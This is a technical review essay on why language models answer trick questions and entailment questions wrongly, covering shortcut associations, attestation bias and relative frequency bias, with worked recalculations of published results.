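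Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many facts from rarely visited pages as from popular ones (94.5% against 99.5%). But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from rarely visited pages, compared with 84.6% of those from popular ones. Some of the difficulty models have with rare facts may therefore lie in recall. However, these results don't show that a competing association blocked the facts, because a model can fail to recall a fact even when there is no strong competing association.

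Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reworded questions that a model had answered wrongly and checked whether any version produced the right answer. Methods for correcting errors worked far better on questions where at least one version did. But for a typical question of this kind, only 17% of rewordings produced a correct answer from one model and 13% from another, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

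### Everyday choices

In TrapQA's other 500 questions, a model must choose between two actions. In one, a supervisor is waiting at an inspection pad to photograph the front bumper of a shuttle bus, and the user asks whether to drive the bus there or walk. The bus has to be there for the photograph, but walking is the tempting answer.

DeepSeek V3.2 Chat got 182 of the 500 questions wrong (36.4%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 81 wrong (16.2%), GPT-5.2 got 44 wrong (8.8%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 18 wrong (3.6%). On 211 questions, at least one model answered incorrectly. GPT wrote these questions and Claude proofread them, so comparisons between models need caution here too. Some answers in the answer key are also debatable. One question asks how to tell a projection operator, during a live show, where to find a spare cable. In the key, sending a chat message is correct and walking over to speak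 to the operator is wrong.

The best-known question of this kind spread on social media in February 2026. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Most models recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

The models usually have the common sense that such questions require. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, that also contained irrelevant numbers. The best model avoided being misled in 54.8% of cases. When a model had identified the problem but complied anyway, the researchers asked about the same point without the original task, and the model could often state it. They had selected requests that a strong model failed, so the results don't show how often users encounter such errors.

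A model can also answer correctly without recognizing the hidden requirement. It might say "drive" because it has understood that the car must be there, or because driving is usually the safer recommendation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Model Says Walk* with 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the requirement. In one pair, the edit changes a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose correctly when the requirement applied, but it still chose the same action 18% of the time when the requirement was removed. TrapQA has no such pairs, so its error rates may understate how often models ignore the requirement.

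### The key-task model

Hu and colleagues explain both the scientist errors and the everyday errors with a simplified mathematical model, in which a language model answers in three steps:

1. The prompt brings up a *key*, a feature that suggests what matters in the question.
2. The key brings up a *task*, such as recalling a particular relation or choosing a means of transport.
3. The task produces an answer.

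In the car-wash question, one path runs from the key "50 metres" through the task "choose how to make a short trip" to the answer "walk". The other runs from "car wash" through "get the car there" to "drive". The researchers call the walking path a shortcut because they assume its key and task appear together in the training data more often than those of the driving path.

The frequency of a path, π(k, t), is the frequency of its key multiplied by the frequency of the task given that key:

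π(k, t) = π(k) × π(t | k)

The following counts are invented.

| | Walking path | Driving path |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that contain the key | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of those that involve the task | 50% | 25% |
| Passages with both | 4,500 | 250 |

The walking path is 18 times as frequent. To get from this ratio to the model's answer, Hu and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Only these two keys and two tasks have any real weight.
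- The rest of the prompt does not change their relative weight, so training frequencies alone determine it.
- Each path leads almost entirely to its own answer, and the shortcut path is at least as confident in its answer as the correct path.

The dominance theorem then states, approximately, that

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≥ [π(shortcut path) / π(correct path)] × [confidence of shortcut path / confidence of correct path] ≥ 1

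If both paths are equally confident, the model gives "walk" 18 times the probability of "drive", or about 95% against 5%.

A second theorem gives a minimum distance between the model's answer and an ideal one. This minimum is half the sum of the model's margin in favour of the wrong answer and the ideal margin in favour of the right one. If the ideal probability of "drive" is 100%, the distance is at least (0.90 + 1)/2, or 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound holds for any reason a model might prefer the wrong answer, so it is not evidence that frequency caused the error.

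### How much the theorem explains

The assumptions already contain much of the theorem's conclusion. The shortcut is by definition the more frequent path, and the second assumption prevents the words "car wash" from counting against it. Since the prompt can't affect the balance between the paths, the more frequent one must be more likely.

The proof also omits a factor that depends on how common the two tasks are with each key. If each key in the example occurs only with its own task, including this factor cuts the ratio from 18 to 9. With other figures, including it could reverse the result.

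Hu and colleagues say the second assumption suits keys that rarely appear together in training. When two keys often appear together, a model can learn which one matters. The scientist questions may not fit this assumption, because the researchers chose pairs with similar fields and awards, and such scientists are likely to appear in the same documents.

A weaker version of the theorem allows the prompt to raise or lower the weight of each path by a factor of up to B. The shortcut still wins if it is more than B² times as frequent, provided that each path still leads to its own answer. With a ratio of 18, "walk" wins if B is 3, because the threshold is 9. If B is 5, the threshold is 25, so the theorem doesn't predict which answer wins.

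Yubo Li and colleagues studied seven models whose exact probabilities they could read. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The need for the car reduced the odds of "walk" at least sevenfold on average in every model, so the prompt changed the relative weight of the answers. But six of the seven models still preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. These results contradict the strict assumption and fit the weaker version, in which the prompt has an effect but not always a large enough one.

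None of these results shows that the association the model followed was more frequent in the training data. That data is private for the four models in TrapQA, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they neither measured the frequencies nor established them as the only cause.

They used fame as a simple substitute for frequency, scoring each scientist by the length of their Wikipedia page, its views from 2020 to 2025 and its number of external links. The wrong candidate was the more famous of the two in 61.3% of questions. If models favoured names that appeared more often in their training data, they should have made more errors on those questions, but they made fewer in all eight settings.

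| Model and setting | Errors when the wrong scientist was more famous | Errors otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 17.40% | 34.19% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 34.69% | 41.25% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 8.20% | 13.52% |

In reply, Hu and colleagues propose that the shortcut is an association between a person and a particular relation, such as Einstein and special relativity, rather than a general preference for famous people. This is possible, but a path's frequency in their model includes the frequency of its key, here the scientist, so fame should still increase errors unless something offsets it.

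Knowledge could offset any effect of fame, because a model is more likely to have learned which prizes a famous scientist won and so can rule that person out more easily. Consistent with this, in all eight settings the model made more errors after missing the probe about the wrong candidate than after missing the one about the right candidate. Repeating the fame comparison only on questions where the model answered both probes correctly would reduce the effect of knowledge.

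To test the reply itself, researchers could use an open model such as OLMo-2 and count how often each scientist appears with the relation in question in its training data. If the explanation is right, errors should become more common as the wrong scientist's count rises relative to the right one's, even when the model answers both probes correctly. A stronger test would set the frequencies in invented biographies, as Wang and colleagues did with surnames, and keep the facts the same. The experiments on knowledge overshadowing also controlled frequencies, but testing this explanation would require separate probes to confirm that the model had learned both facts.

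### Detecting the errors

Hu and colleagues tried eight ways of detecting wrong answers to the scientist questions, using a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | All questions | Questions where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|
| Internal representations (three methods) | 0.569–0.657 | 0.573–0.730 |
| Uncertainty (three methods) | 0.528–0.580 | 0.518–0.593 |
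| Full profiles, basic check | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| Full profiles, contrastive check | 0.987 | 0.926 |

Without outside evidence, the uncertainty methods did little better than chance. The contrastive check, which compares the two candidates, worked very well, but it used both scientists' profiles. Supplying those profiles before the answer prevented nearly all the errors in the larger models. The check is therefore most useful when reliable evidence becomes available only after the model has answered.

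Kim and colleagues found a related weakness when they re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The detectors flagged answers that expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors, even though a reader already has reason to doubt an answer that begins "I'm not sure".

The models' own confidence ratings helped identify errors in some cases. Gemini at the low setting gave its correct answers an average rating of 97 out of 100 and its wrong answers 76. DeepSeek V3.2 Chat averaged 85 for both, so rejecting its less confident answers would probably have removed few errors without also removing many correct answers.

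## Affirming a conclusion because the model already believes it

On the TrapQA questions, models failed to apply facts they could state. A model can also make the opposite mistake and apply a fact it should set aside. In attestation bias, for example, a model is more likely to answer "entails" when it already judges the hypothesis true.

In two experiments published in December 2023, McKenna and colleagues measured the bias in Meta's LLaMA-65B, Google's PaLM-540B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). LLaMA and PaLM had received only pre-training, whereas OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the error rates below do not describe current products.

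### The Levy/Holt dataset

McKenna and colleagues needed questions that a person can answer from the meaning of the words alone, so they took them from the Levy/Holt dataset. In this dataset, the premise and hypothesis name the same two things and differ only in the predicate, the words that connect them. One premise is "ephedrine is widely used in medicine" and its hypothesis is "ephedrine is used in medicine". A reader can see that the hypothesis follows without knowing what ephedrine is.

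Levy and Dagan (2016), in *Annotating Relation Inference in Context via Question Answering*, built the first version of the dataset by turning inference into question answering. In an example from *Entailment Graph Learning with Textual Entailment and Soft Transitivity* (2022), paid workers saw the question "Which medicine cures the infection?" and the candidate answer "Griseofulvin is preferred for the infection". If they accepted the answer, the dataset recorded that "is preferred for" entails "cures".

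This method produced about 16,000 examples, but the workers often got the direction of entailment wrong. Holt (2019), in *Probabilistic Models of Relational Implication*, asked three better-qualified annotators to relabel 150 pairs that the workers had marked as entailments. The annotators agreed with only 53% of the original labels. In 49 of the 150 pairs, the entailment held only in the reverse direction. For example, the workers had accepted that if an animal "once lived in" America, it "lives in" America.

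Holt then had new workers relabel all the pairs marked as entailments. The workers had to score over 90% on a qualifying test, and they judged each pair in both directions, one after the other. Agreement with the expert annotators rose to 95%. The new questions also replaced each specific substance or person with a category, so the workers could not rely on what they already knew about it. For example, "ephedrine" became "material", and the workers judged whether a material that is widely used in medicine is used in medicine.

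McKenna and colleagues used the 1,784 test questions whose entailment holds in only one direction. Each pair appears in both directions, so the correct answer is "entails" for exactly half the questions.

Some labels in the full dataset of 18,407 pairs are still doubtful. *From the One, Judge of the Whole* (2023) found 89 pairs that carried both labels, and 159 that broke the rule that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. Five annotators relabelled these pairs and agreed only moderately (0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models* (2022) also warns that fine-tuned models can exploit patterns left by how the pairs were selected. McKenna and colleagues did no fine-tuning, which reduces this risk.

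### The two prompts

Every NLI prompt began with four solved examples and a short explanation of each answer.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Google bought YouTube | Google owns YouTube | Entailment |
| Google owns YouTube | Google bought YouTube | Neutral |
| John went to the mall | John drove to the mall | Neutral |
| John drove to the mall | John went to the mall | Entailment |

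The model then read a new pair and chose entailment, neutral or contradiction. The researchers counted neutral and contradiction together as "does not entail". The examples were necessary because without them LLaMA scored only 56.6 and PaLM 61.5 on the development questions, where guessing scores 50. The examples raised these scores to 65.0 and 80.2.

The second example is the kind of case in which attestation bias causes errors. The hypothesis is true because Google did buy YouTube, but the premise does not establish this, since a company can come to own another in other ways. Every model was therefore given a worked example of a true but unsupported hypothesis before it answered.

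To measure attestation, the researchers showed the model the hypothesis alone, in a separate prompt, and asked whether it was true, unknown or false. The examples in this prompt were "Google bought YouTube" (true), "Yoshua Bengio likes oak trees" (unknown) and "The sun rises from the west" (false). A hypothesis counted as attested if the model answered "true". The researchers used the models' answers because the training corpora were private or too large to search.

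### Replacing the premise at random

On the original questions, all three models answered "entails" more often when they judged the hypothesis true. This could happen even if their beliefs didn't influence their answers, since hypotheses that follow from their premises may also be true more often. The random-premise test removes the support for the hypothesis but leaves the hypothesis unchanged.

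One original pair has the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The researchers' program identified the two names as a person and a location, then replaced the premise's predicate with a random one from the dataset that can connect a person with a location. The new premise was "George Bush resided in Texas".

The correct answer is now "neutral", and nearly every answer of "entails" in this test is a false positive.

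The table shows how often each model answered "entails".

| Premise and hypothesis | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original premise, attested hypothesis | 63.6% | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Original premise, other hypothesis | 37.1% | 63.6% | 41.2% |
| Random premise, attested hypothesis | 39.7% | 41.3% | 39.9% |
| Random premise, other hypothesis | 20.7% | 18.8% | 19.9% |

When the premise was random, GPT-3.5 incorrectly answered "entails" for 41.3% of the hypotheses it labeled true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM.

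The premise still affected the answers. When the researchers replaced it, GPT-3.5's rate of answering "entails" for attested hypotheses fell from 77.6% to 41.3%. The claim in the paper's abstract that models affirm attested hypotheses "regardless of the premise" is too strong if it means that the premise has no effect.

McKenna and colleagues illustrate the practical risk with a company that uses a language model to answer employees' questions about its staff rulebook. Even though the model is given the rulebook with each question, it may answer from pre-training text about other employers, and the employee has no easy way to tell.

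### Premises that support the hypothesis by chance

A randomly chosen predicate occasionally entails the hypothesis. McKenna and colleagues checked by hand and found that 9.6% of the random premises did. For those questions, "entails" was the right answer, but the published rates count it as an error.

The paper does not calculate how far this could change the ratios, but its figures allow a worst case. Assume that every accidental entailment involves an attested hypothesis, and that GPT-3.5 affirmed all of them. Let *a* be the proportion of hypotheses that GPT-3.5 judged true. Accidental entailments then make up e = 0.096/a of the attested group, and the corrected false-positive rate for that group is:

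(0.413 − e) / (1 − e)

The numerator excludes the correct answers, and the denominator excludes the questions for which "entails" was correct. The rate for the other hypotheses stays at 18.8%.

| Proportion of hypotheses attested | Accidental entailments among them | Corrected false-positive rate | Ratio to 18.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three-quarters (74%) | 13.0% | 32.6% | 1.7 |
| Half | 19.2% | 27.4% | 1.5 |
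| One third | 28.8% | 17.6% | 0.9 |

If GPT-3.5 had judged only a third of the hypotheses true, accidental entailments could account for the whole gap. The paper does not give the proportion directly, but its other results imply that it was about 74%. On the original questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 92.3% of the true entailments (its recall), and 62.4% of its "entails" answers were correct (its precision). Since half of the questions are true entailments, it must have answered "entails" to about 74% of all the questions (0.5 × 0.923/0.624). It gave that answer for 77.6% of the hypotheses it judged true and 63.6% of the others, and the two rates average 74% only if it judged about 74% of the hypotheses true.

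The same calculation gives about 53% for LLaMA and 42% for PaLM. Combining these proportions with the rates in the random-premise test gives an average false-positive rate of 31.5% across the three models. The paper reports 31.3%, so the estimates are probably close.

In the worst case, the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.7 for GPT-3.5, from 1.9 to 1.3 for LLaMA and from 2.0 to 1.1 for PaLM. GPT-3.5 would still show a clear effect, but PaLM's would almost disappear.

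The worst case is unlikely, however, because the figures above require all the accidental entailments to be among the attested hypotheses. Some concentration there is plausible, since a broad claim such as "ephedrine is used in medicine" is both likely to be true and easy to support. But if accidental entailments were equally common among attested and other hypotheses, and GPT-3.5 affirmed all of them, removing them would *raise* its ratio to about 3.4.

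Based on the estimated proportions, GPT-3.5 would have made about 47% fewer false positives if it had affirmed attested hypotheses only as often as other hypotheses. LLaMA would have made about 33% fewer and PaLM about 30% fewer. These figures use the published rates and don't correct for accidental entailments.

### Changing the names

The random-premise test compares different hypotheses, and the ones a model judges true may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as how general their wording is. The second experiment kept the predicates and changed the names. If a model judges only whether one predicate implies another, its answers should stay the same.

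McKenna and colleagues made three new versions of every question. The first replaced names with type labels, such as "location X". The other two replaced them with real names of the same type, drawn at random from a large collection of news articles. One used names from the 5% mentioned least often, and the other used names from the 5% mentioned most often.

The table's last column shows the percentage of non-entailments that GPT-3.5 wrongly affirmed. The paper does not report these percentages, but they can be calculated from the precision and recall.

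| Names | Example of a premise | Precision | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | India exports tons of rice | 62.4% | 92.3% | 55.6% |
| Type labels | Location X exports tons of food Y | 65.1% | 75.7% | 40.6% |
| Rare | Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies | 65.5% | 66.5% | 35.0% |
| Common | Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith | 68.8% | 55.3% | 25.1% |

In every example, the hypothesis is the premise with "tons of" removed, so the premise entails it. Yet with common names, GPT-3.5 missed almost half of these entailments.

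McKenna and colleagues conclude that names act as "indices" to a model's memory. On this account, "India" and "rice" together trigger recall of training text about Indian rice exports, which makes the hypothesis look correct. "Sloterdijk" and "oatmeal cookies" trigger no such recall, so the model is less likely to answer "entails". This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models trained on varied biographies tie each fact to the person's name.

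The false positives also support this account. If GPT-3.5 was affirming hypotheses because of stored statements, without checking the premise, removing the familiar names should reduce wrong affirmations as well as correct ones. False positives fell from 55.6% to 25.1%.

This also means the loss of recall overstates the damage to the model's reasoning. GPT-3.5 answered "entails" to 74% of the original questions but only 40% of those with common names. It rejected more true entailments but also more false ones, so its accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 65.1%. PaLM's accuracy fell further, from 73.9% to 65.4%.

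McKenna and colleagues also claim that models get worse at drawing new inferences about a name the more text about it they were trained on. Recall was lower with common names than with rare ones in all three models. But precision was higher, and overall accuracy differed by only 0.6 points in GPT-3.5, 0.2 in LLaMA and 1.1 in PaLM. With common names, the models were less likely to answer "entails" but not much worse at telling which hypotheses follow.

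One possible reason is that a model has learned enough about Helsinki to rate it an unlikely exporter of apples. That knowledge would then still influence its inference, but because the new statement is implausible, not because the model lacks a stored copy of it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the researchers did not report which new hypotheses the models classified as false and which as unknown.

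The researchers repeated the test on RTE-1, an older dataset with longer, more varied sentences. Its answers often depend on more than two predicates. The results on this dataset are weaker. The table gives recall.

| Names | LLaMA, Levy/Holt | PaLM, Levy/Holt | LLaMA, RTE-1 | GPT-3.5, RTE-1 | PaLM, RTE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 76.2% | 52.5% | 96.5% | 84.0% |
| Type labels | 66.9% | 50.8% | 57.3% | 91.3% | 71.5% |
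| Rare | 63.8% | 58.7% | 60.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Common | 53.7% | 52.4% | 51.5% | 80.5% | 82.0% |

On RTE-1, GPT-3.5 followed the same pattern, with a smaller drop. LLaMA recognised more entailments with type labels or rare names than with the original names. The researchers attribute this to the dataset being difficult for a comparatively weak model. PaLM lost 12.5 points with type labels but only about two with real names, so the unnatural labels may have caused much of the larger drop.

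McKenna and colleagues point out that on RTE-1, too, all three models had lower recall with common names than with rare ones. RTE-1 has 800 test questions, half of them entailments, so the difference is two questions for PaLM and eight for GPT-3.5. Only LLaMA's difference of nine points is substantial.

### Telling the model to ignore truth

The researchers tested whether explaining the task more clearly would prevent the problem in GPT-3.5, the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions. They called the statements hypothetical and added the sentence "Ignore the veracity of these statements" before the solved examples.

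| GPT-3.5 answers "entails" | Standard prompt | Told to ignore truth |
|---|---|---|
| Random premise, attested hypothesis | 41.3% | 39.0% |
| Random premise, other hypothesis | 18.8% | 17.6% |
| Original premise, attested hypothesis | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Original premise, other hypothesis | 63.6% | 57.8% |

The instruction made GPT-3.5 slightly less likely to answer "entails" whether or not the hypothesis was attested. With random premises, a false positive was still 2.2 times as likely for an attested hypothesis. On the original questions, the gap between attested and other hypotheses widened from 14.0 to 16.5 points.

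With the instruction, the model's recall still fell when the names were changed, from 90.8% with the original names to 69.3% with type labels, 68.4% with rare names and 58.1% with common names. These results come from one wording of the instruction and one model, and McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might work better.

### Belief and presence in the corpus

The experiments show that models more readily affirm a hypothesis when they judge it true. McKenna and colleagues interpret that judgment as a sign that the hypothesis appeared in the training text. But a model can judge a statement true without having been trained on it. For example, the dataset includes the hypothesis that kanamycin, an antibiotic, is useful in infections, which a model could infer from what it has learned about antibiotics in general.

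If the models' answers were only a noisy measure of what the corpus contains, the noise would tend to make the effect look smaller than it is. The more serious possibility is that a hypothesis's plausibility leads a model to answer "true" in one prompt and "entails" in the other, whether or not any document states the hypothesis.

People also tend to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call belief bias. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies that found the same tendency in language models, and describes its mechanisms as poorly understood. Many of these studies use syllogisms, short arguments in which a conclusion is supposed to follow from two premises. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that 12 of 14 models did better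 when logic and belief pointed to the same answer, although the difference was under two percentage points in the strongest models.

Another concern is that a single model's peculiarities, such as a reaction to certain words, could affect its answers to both prompts. McKenna and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating a related comparison using a majority vote of the three models on whether each hypothesis was true, and large gaps remained. The vote makes individual quirks a less likely explanation, but it does not distinguish memory from plausibility, because all three models may label the same statements true for being plausible.

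Counts from actual text would test this more directly. In *Evaluating Relation Inference via Question Answering*, Levy and Dagan extracted over 63 million different statements from a Google collection of text and recorded how often each appeared. "Chocolate is made from the cocoa bean", for example, appeared 22 times. Researchers could compare hypotheses that appear in such a collection with equally plausible ones that do not. With an open model such as OLMo-2, they could search the training corpus itself. If memory is responsible, false positives should be more common for statements in the corpus than for other statements the model judges equally likely to be true.

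### Whether pre-training is the cause

McKenna and colleagues attribute attestation bias to pre-training because it appears in LLaMA and PaLM, which had no later training. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) repeats this attribution. For these two models, the reasoning is sound insofar as it rules out instruction training as the cause, since neither model received it.

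Later training may still have an influence. GPT-3.5 had the highest ratio of the three, but it differs from the others in size, corpus and developer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of its extra training. Comparing a model before and after instruction training would be more informative. McKenna and colleagues mention that versions of LLaMA fine-tuned by other groups did not behave significantly differently on their task, but give no figures.

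Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, made this comparison for two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They scored belief bias from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model was more likely to accept an argument when its conclusion was believable, and zero means believability had no consistent effect.

| Arguments tested | OLMo, pre-trained only | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pre-trained only | T5, fine-tuned |
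|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Invalid | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

None of the scores differed significantly from zero before fine-tuning, but all of them did afterward. The scores for invalid arguments, which are the most comparable to McKenna and colleagues' false positives, rose sharply in both models. Taken alone, these results suggest that fine-tuning creates the bias.

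Itzhak and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from a second experiment. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction dataset and on the other model's, three times each, and measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data were not the main source of the biases. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits the data, where 1 is perfect, grouping the models by pre-training scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028.

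Even the higher score indicates considerable overlap between the groups, and belief bias contributed only a small part of that score. For belief bias on valid arguments, most versions of OLMo kept a negative score and most versions of T5 a positive one, whichever dataset the researchers used. This is evidence that pre-training influences the direction of the bias, even though the bias became visible only after fine-tuning. The experiment included only two pre-trained models, but versions of Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped by pre-training in a further comparison.

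The near-zero scores of OLMo and T5 before fine-tuning seem to conflict with the strong effect in LLaMA and PaLM. OLMo and T5 may have scored near zero because they could not do the task. A model that answers almost at random shows no consistent bias, whatever it has learned. LLaMA and PaLM were also close to chance until McKenna and colleagues gave them solved examples, and both are much larger than the models in the later study.

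Even in LLaMA and PaLM, the bias could come from more than one part of pre-training. McKenna and colleagues point to the prediction objective, which rewards a model for memorising statements. But a model might also rely on whether the hypothesis seems true because it never learned to judge entailment well. To test the first explanation, researchers would need to train two copies of a model on texts that differ only in whether they state certain hypotheses, then give both the random-premise test.

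## Affirming a conclusion because its wording is more common

Attestation bias depends on what a model has learned about the people, places or things in a hypothesis. A model has learned little about a label such as "location X", but the models that McKenna and colleagues tested still affirmed unsupported hypotheses about such labels. They did so especially when the hypothesis had a more common predicate than the premise, a tendency called relative frequency bias.

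### Why general words tend to be more common

A general word such as "run" applies wherever a more specific word such as "sprint" does, and in many other cases. If writers chose at random among true descriptions, "run" would therefore be the more common word. "She sprinted" entails "She ran", but not the reverse. So when an inference is valid, the hypothesis tends to contain the more common word.

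The pattern has exceptions because writers prefer everyday words. *Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models* draws on psychological research from the 1970s about "basic level" categories, such as "dog" and "table", which children learn early and adults use most. Words become rarer both as they get more specific than this level, like "defenestrate", and as they get more general, like "actuate". For example, "Tom is a cat" entails "Tom is a mammal", even though "cat" is the more common word. These exceptions are a minority because there are far more specific words than very general ones.

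In *More than just Frequency?*, Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde (2021) measured how often the more general of two nouns is also the more common one. They took 106,397 pairs from WordNet, a database that links English words to more general and more specific ones, and counted how often each noun appeared in 1.9 billion words of web text. The more general noun was more common in 73% of pairs. In four smaller collections, the figure ranged from 62% to 77%.

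*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) found that the more general verbs in WordNet were about three times as frequent on average as the more specific ones. A few very common verbs could account for much of that average, so it doesn't show in how many pairs the general verb is more common than the specific one.

### Deciding entailment by frequency

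A model could use this regularity to answer "entails" whenever the premise's predicate is rarer than the hypothesis's, regardless of what the predicates mean. McKenna and colleagues illustrate this rule with two statements about whiskey, in which "consists chiefly of" is rarer than "contains".

| Premise | Hypothesis | Rarer side | Answer by the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol | Whiskey contains alcohol | Premise | Entails | Entails |
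| Whiskey contains alcohol | Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol | Hypothesis | Does not entail | Does not entail |

The rule gives the right answer in both directions without using the meaning of either phrase.

To apply it to whole datasets, the researchers estimated how common each predicate is using Google N-grams, which counts words and short phrases in digitised books. They averaged the frequencies for 1950 to 2019, left out the names in each statement, and reduced verbs to their base form so that "contains" and "contained" counted together. Because small differences in such counts mean little, they set a minimum difference, which excluded a third of the items as roughly equal.

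The table shows how well the rule does on the remaining items. It also compares the accuracy of the three models with that of a program that follows the rule where it applies and tosses a coin for the rest. The percentages are calculated from the counts in the paper and from the models' precision and recall.

| | Levy/Holt | RTE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a clear difference in frequency | 1,192 | 533 |
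| Items where the rule gives the correct answer | 972 (82%) | 286 (54%) |
| Rule plus coin toss, all items | 71% | 52% |
| LLaMA-65B | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 87% |
| PaLM-540B | 74% | 87% |

On Levy/Holt, a rule that combines word counts with random guesses would beat LLaMA and GPT-3.5. A good score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model understands them. On RTE-1, the same rule is barely better than chance, but all three models do much better, so they must be using other information.

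The rule also works unusually well on the Levy/Holt questions because they consist entirely of one-way entailments and their reverses, whereas most pairs of predicates are unrelated. The full Levy/Holt test set contains 9,198 unrelated pairs, according to *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022). If the premise were the rarer predicate in half of them, the rule would wrongly label about 4,600 as entailments.

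### Random premises with the names removed

To test whether the models' errors follow this rule, McKenna and colleagues ran the random-premise test with the original names and again with type labels in their place. With the labels, GPT-3.5 judged only two hypotheses true, LLaMA judged 6.2% true, and PaLM judged 3.9% true, so few of the remaining errors could come from recalling a particular statement.

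With the names removed, LLaMA was 1.6 times as likely to give a false positive when the premise was rarer than the hypothesis as when the hypothesis was rarer. The ratio was 1.8 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM.

With the original names, the models produced more false positives overall, but relative frequency had less effect. McKenna and colleagues suggest that the two biases compete. A model can rely on what it has memorised about names it recognises, but may rely more on the predicates when it doesn't recognise the names.

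A simpler explanation is that errors from memory lower the ratio. For example, using invented figures, a model might wrongly affirm 20% of hypotheses when the premise is rarer and 10% when it is more common, a ratio of 2, if the text contains no names. If familiar names add 15 percentage points to both groups, the rates become 35% and 25%, and the ratio falls to 1.4, although the predicates still make a difference of 10 points. The lower ratio therefore doesn't show by itself that the predicates influenced the model less.

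### Other explanations for the ratios

Roughly 10% of random premises support the hypothesis by accident. This is a more serious problem here than for attestation bias, because a random premise is more likely to support a common, general hypothesis than a rare, specific one.

If the two frequency groups are equal in size, and 82% of the accidental entailments have the rarer premise, as in the original questions, then about 15.7% of the items in the first group are real entailments, compared with 3.5% in the second. A model with no frequency bias that accepts 76% of real entailments (GPT-3.5's recall with type labels) and 15% of everything else would answer "entails" to 24.5% of the first group and 17.1% of the second, a ratio of 1.4. On these assumptions, accidental entailments could explain a substantial part of GPT-3.5's ratio of 1.8, but not all of it. They would explain less of PaLM's,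 because PaLM accepted only 51% of real entailments with type labels. Removing the accidental entailments by hand would show how much of each ratio they explain.

The comparison also doesn't establish that *relative* frequency matters. Items with a premise rarer than the hypothesis will tend to have common hypotheses, and a model might be more likely to affirm a commonly worded hypothesis whatever the premise. Researchers could check this by pairing each hypothesis with several random premises, some rarer than the hypothesis and some more common. If only the hypothesis matters, changing the premise's frequency should make no difference.

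Length is another possible cue. A phrase can never be more common than a shorter phrase it contains, so "exports tons of" can't be more common than "exports". A model that affirms conclusions shorter than their premises would therefore often give the same answers as one that affirms conclusions with more common wording.

The prompt may contribute too. Its solved examples about driving to the mall are correct, but they also show an inference from a rarer verb to a more common one.

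As with attestation bias, McKenna and colleagues attribute this bias to pre-training because it appears in LLaMA and PaLM. Pre-training plausibly gives models the information they would need, since Michaelov and colleagues found that overall word frequency is one of the first things models learn. But neither finding shows that a model compares the two frequencies when it answers.

### What fine-tuning adds

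If a model has not learned directional inference in pre-training, developers might try to teach it with labelled examples. The 2022 study of directional inference tested this with RoBERTa and BERT. On its main measure, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, RoBERTa scored 82.9 on new directional questions after fine-tuning on others from Levy/Holt. A version that never saw the premise still scored 48.9, well above chance, so the higher score is not clear evidence that RoBERTa learned directional inference.

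The researchers did not identify the clues in the hypotheses, but frequency is a likely one. In each pair of directional questions, the answer is "entails" when the more general statement is the hypothesis, so a hypothesis with common wording is more likely to have that label.

RoBERTa's training on the directional questions was of little use on other tasks. It then scored 9.9 at distinguishing paraphrases from unrelated statements and 15.1 on BoOQA, a new benchmark for judging whether news articles support a statement. BERT scored 15.9 on BoOQA without fine-tuning, by comparing how similar the statements were.

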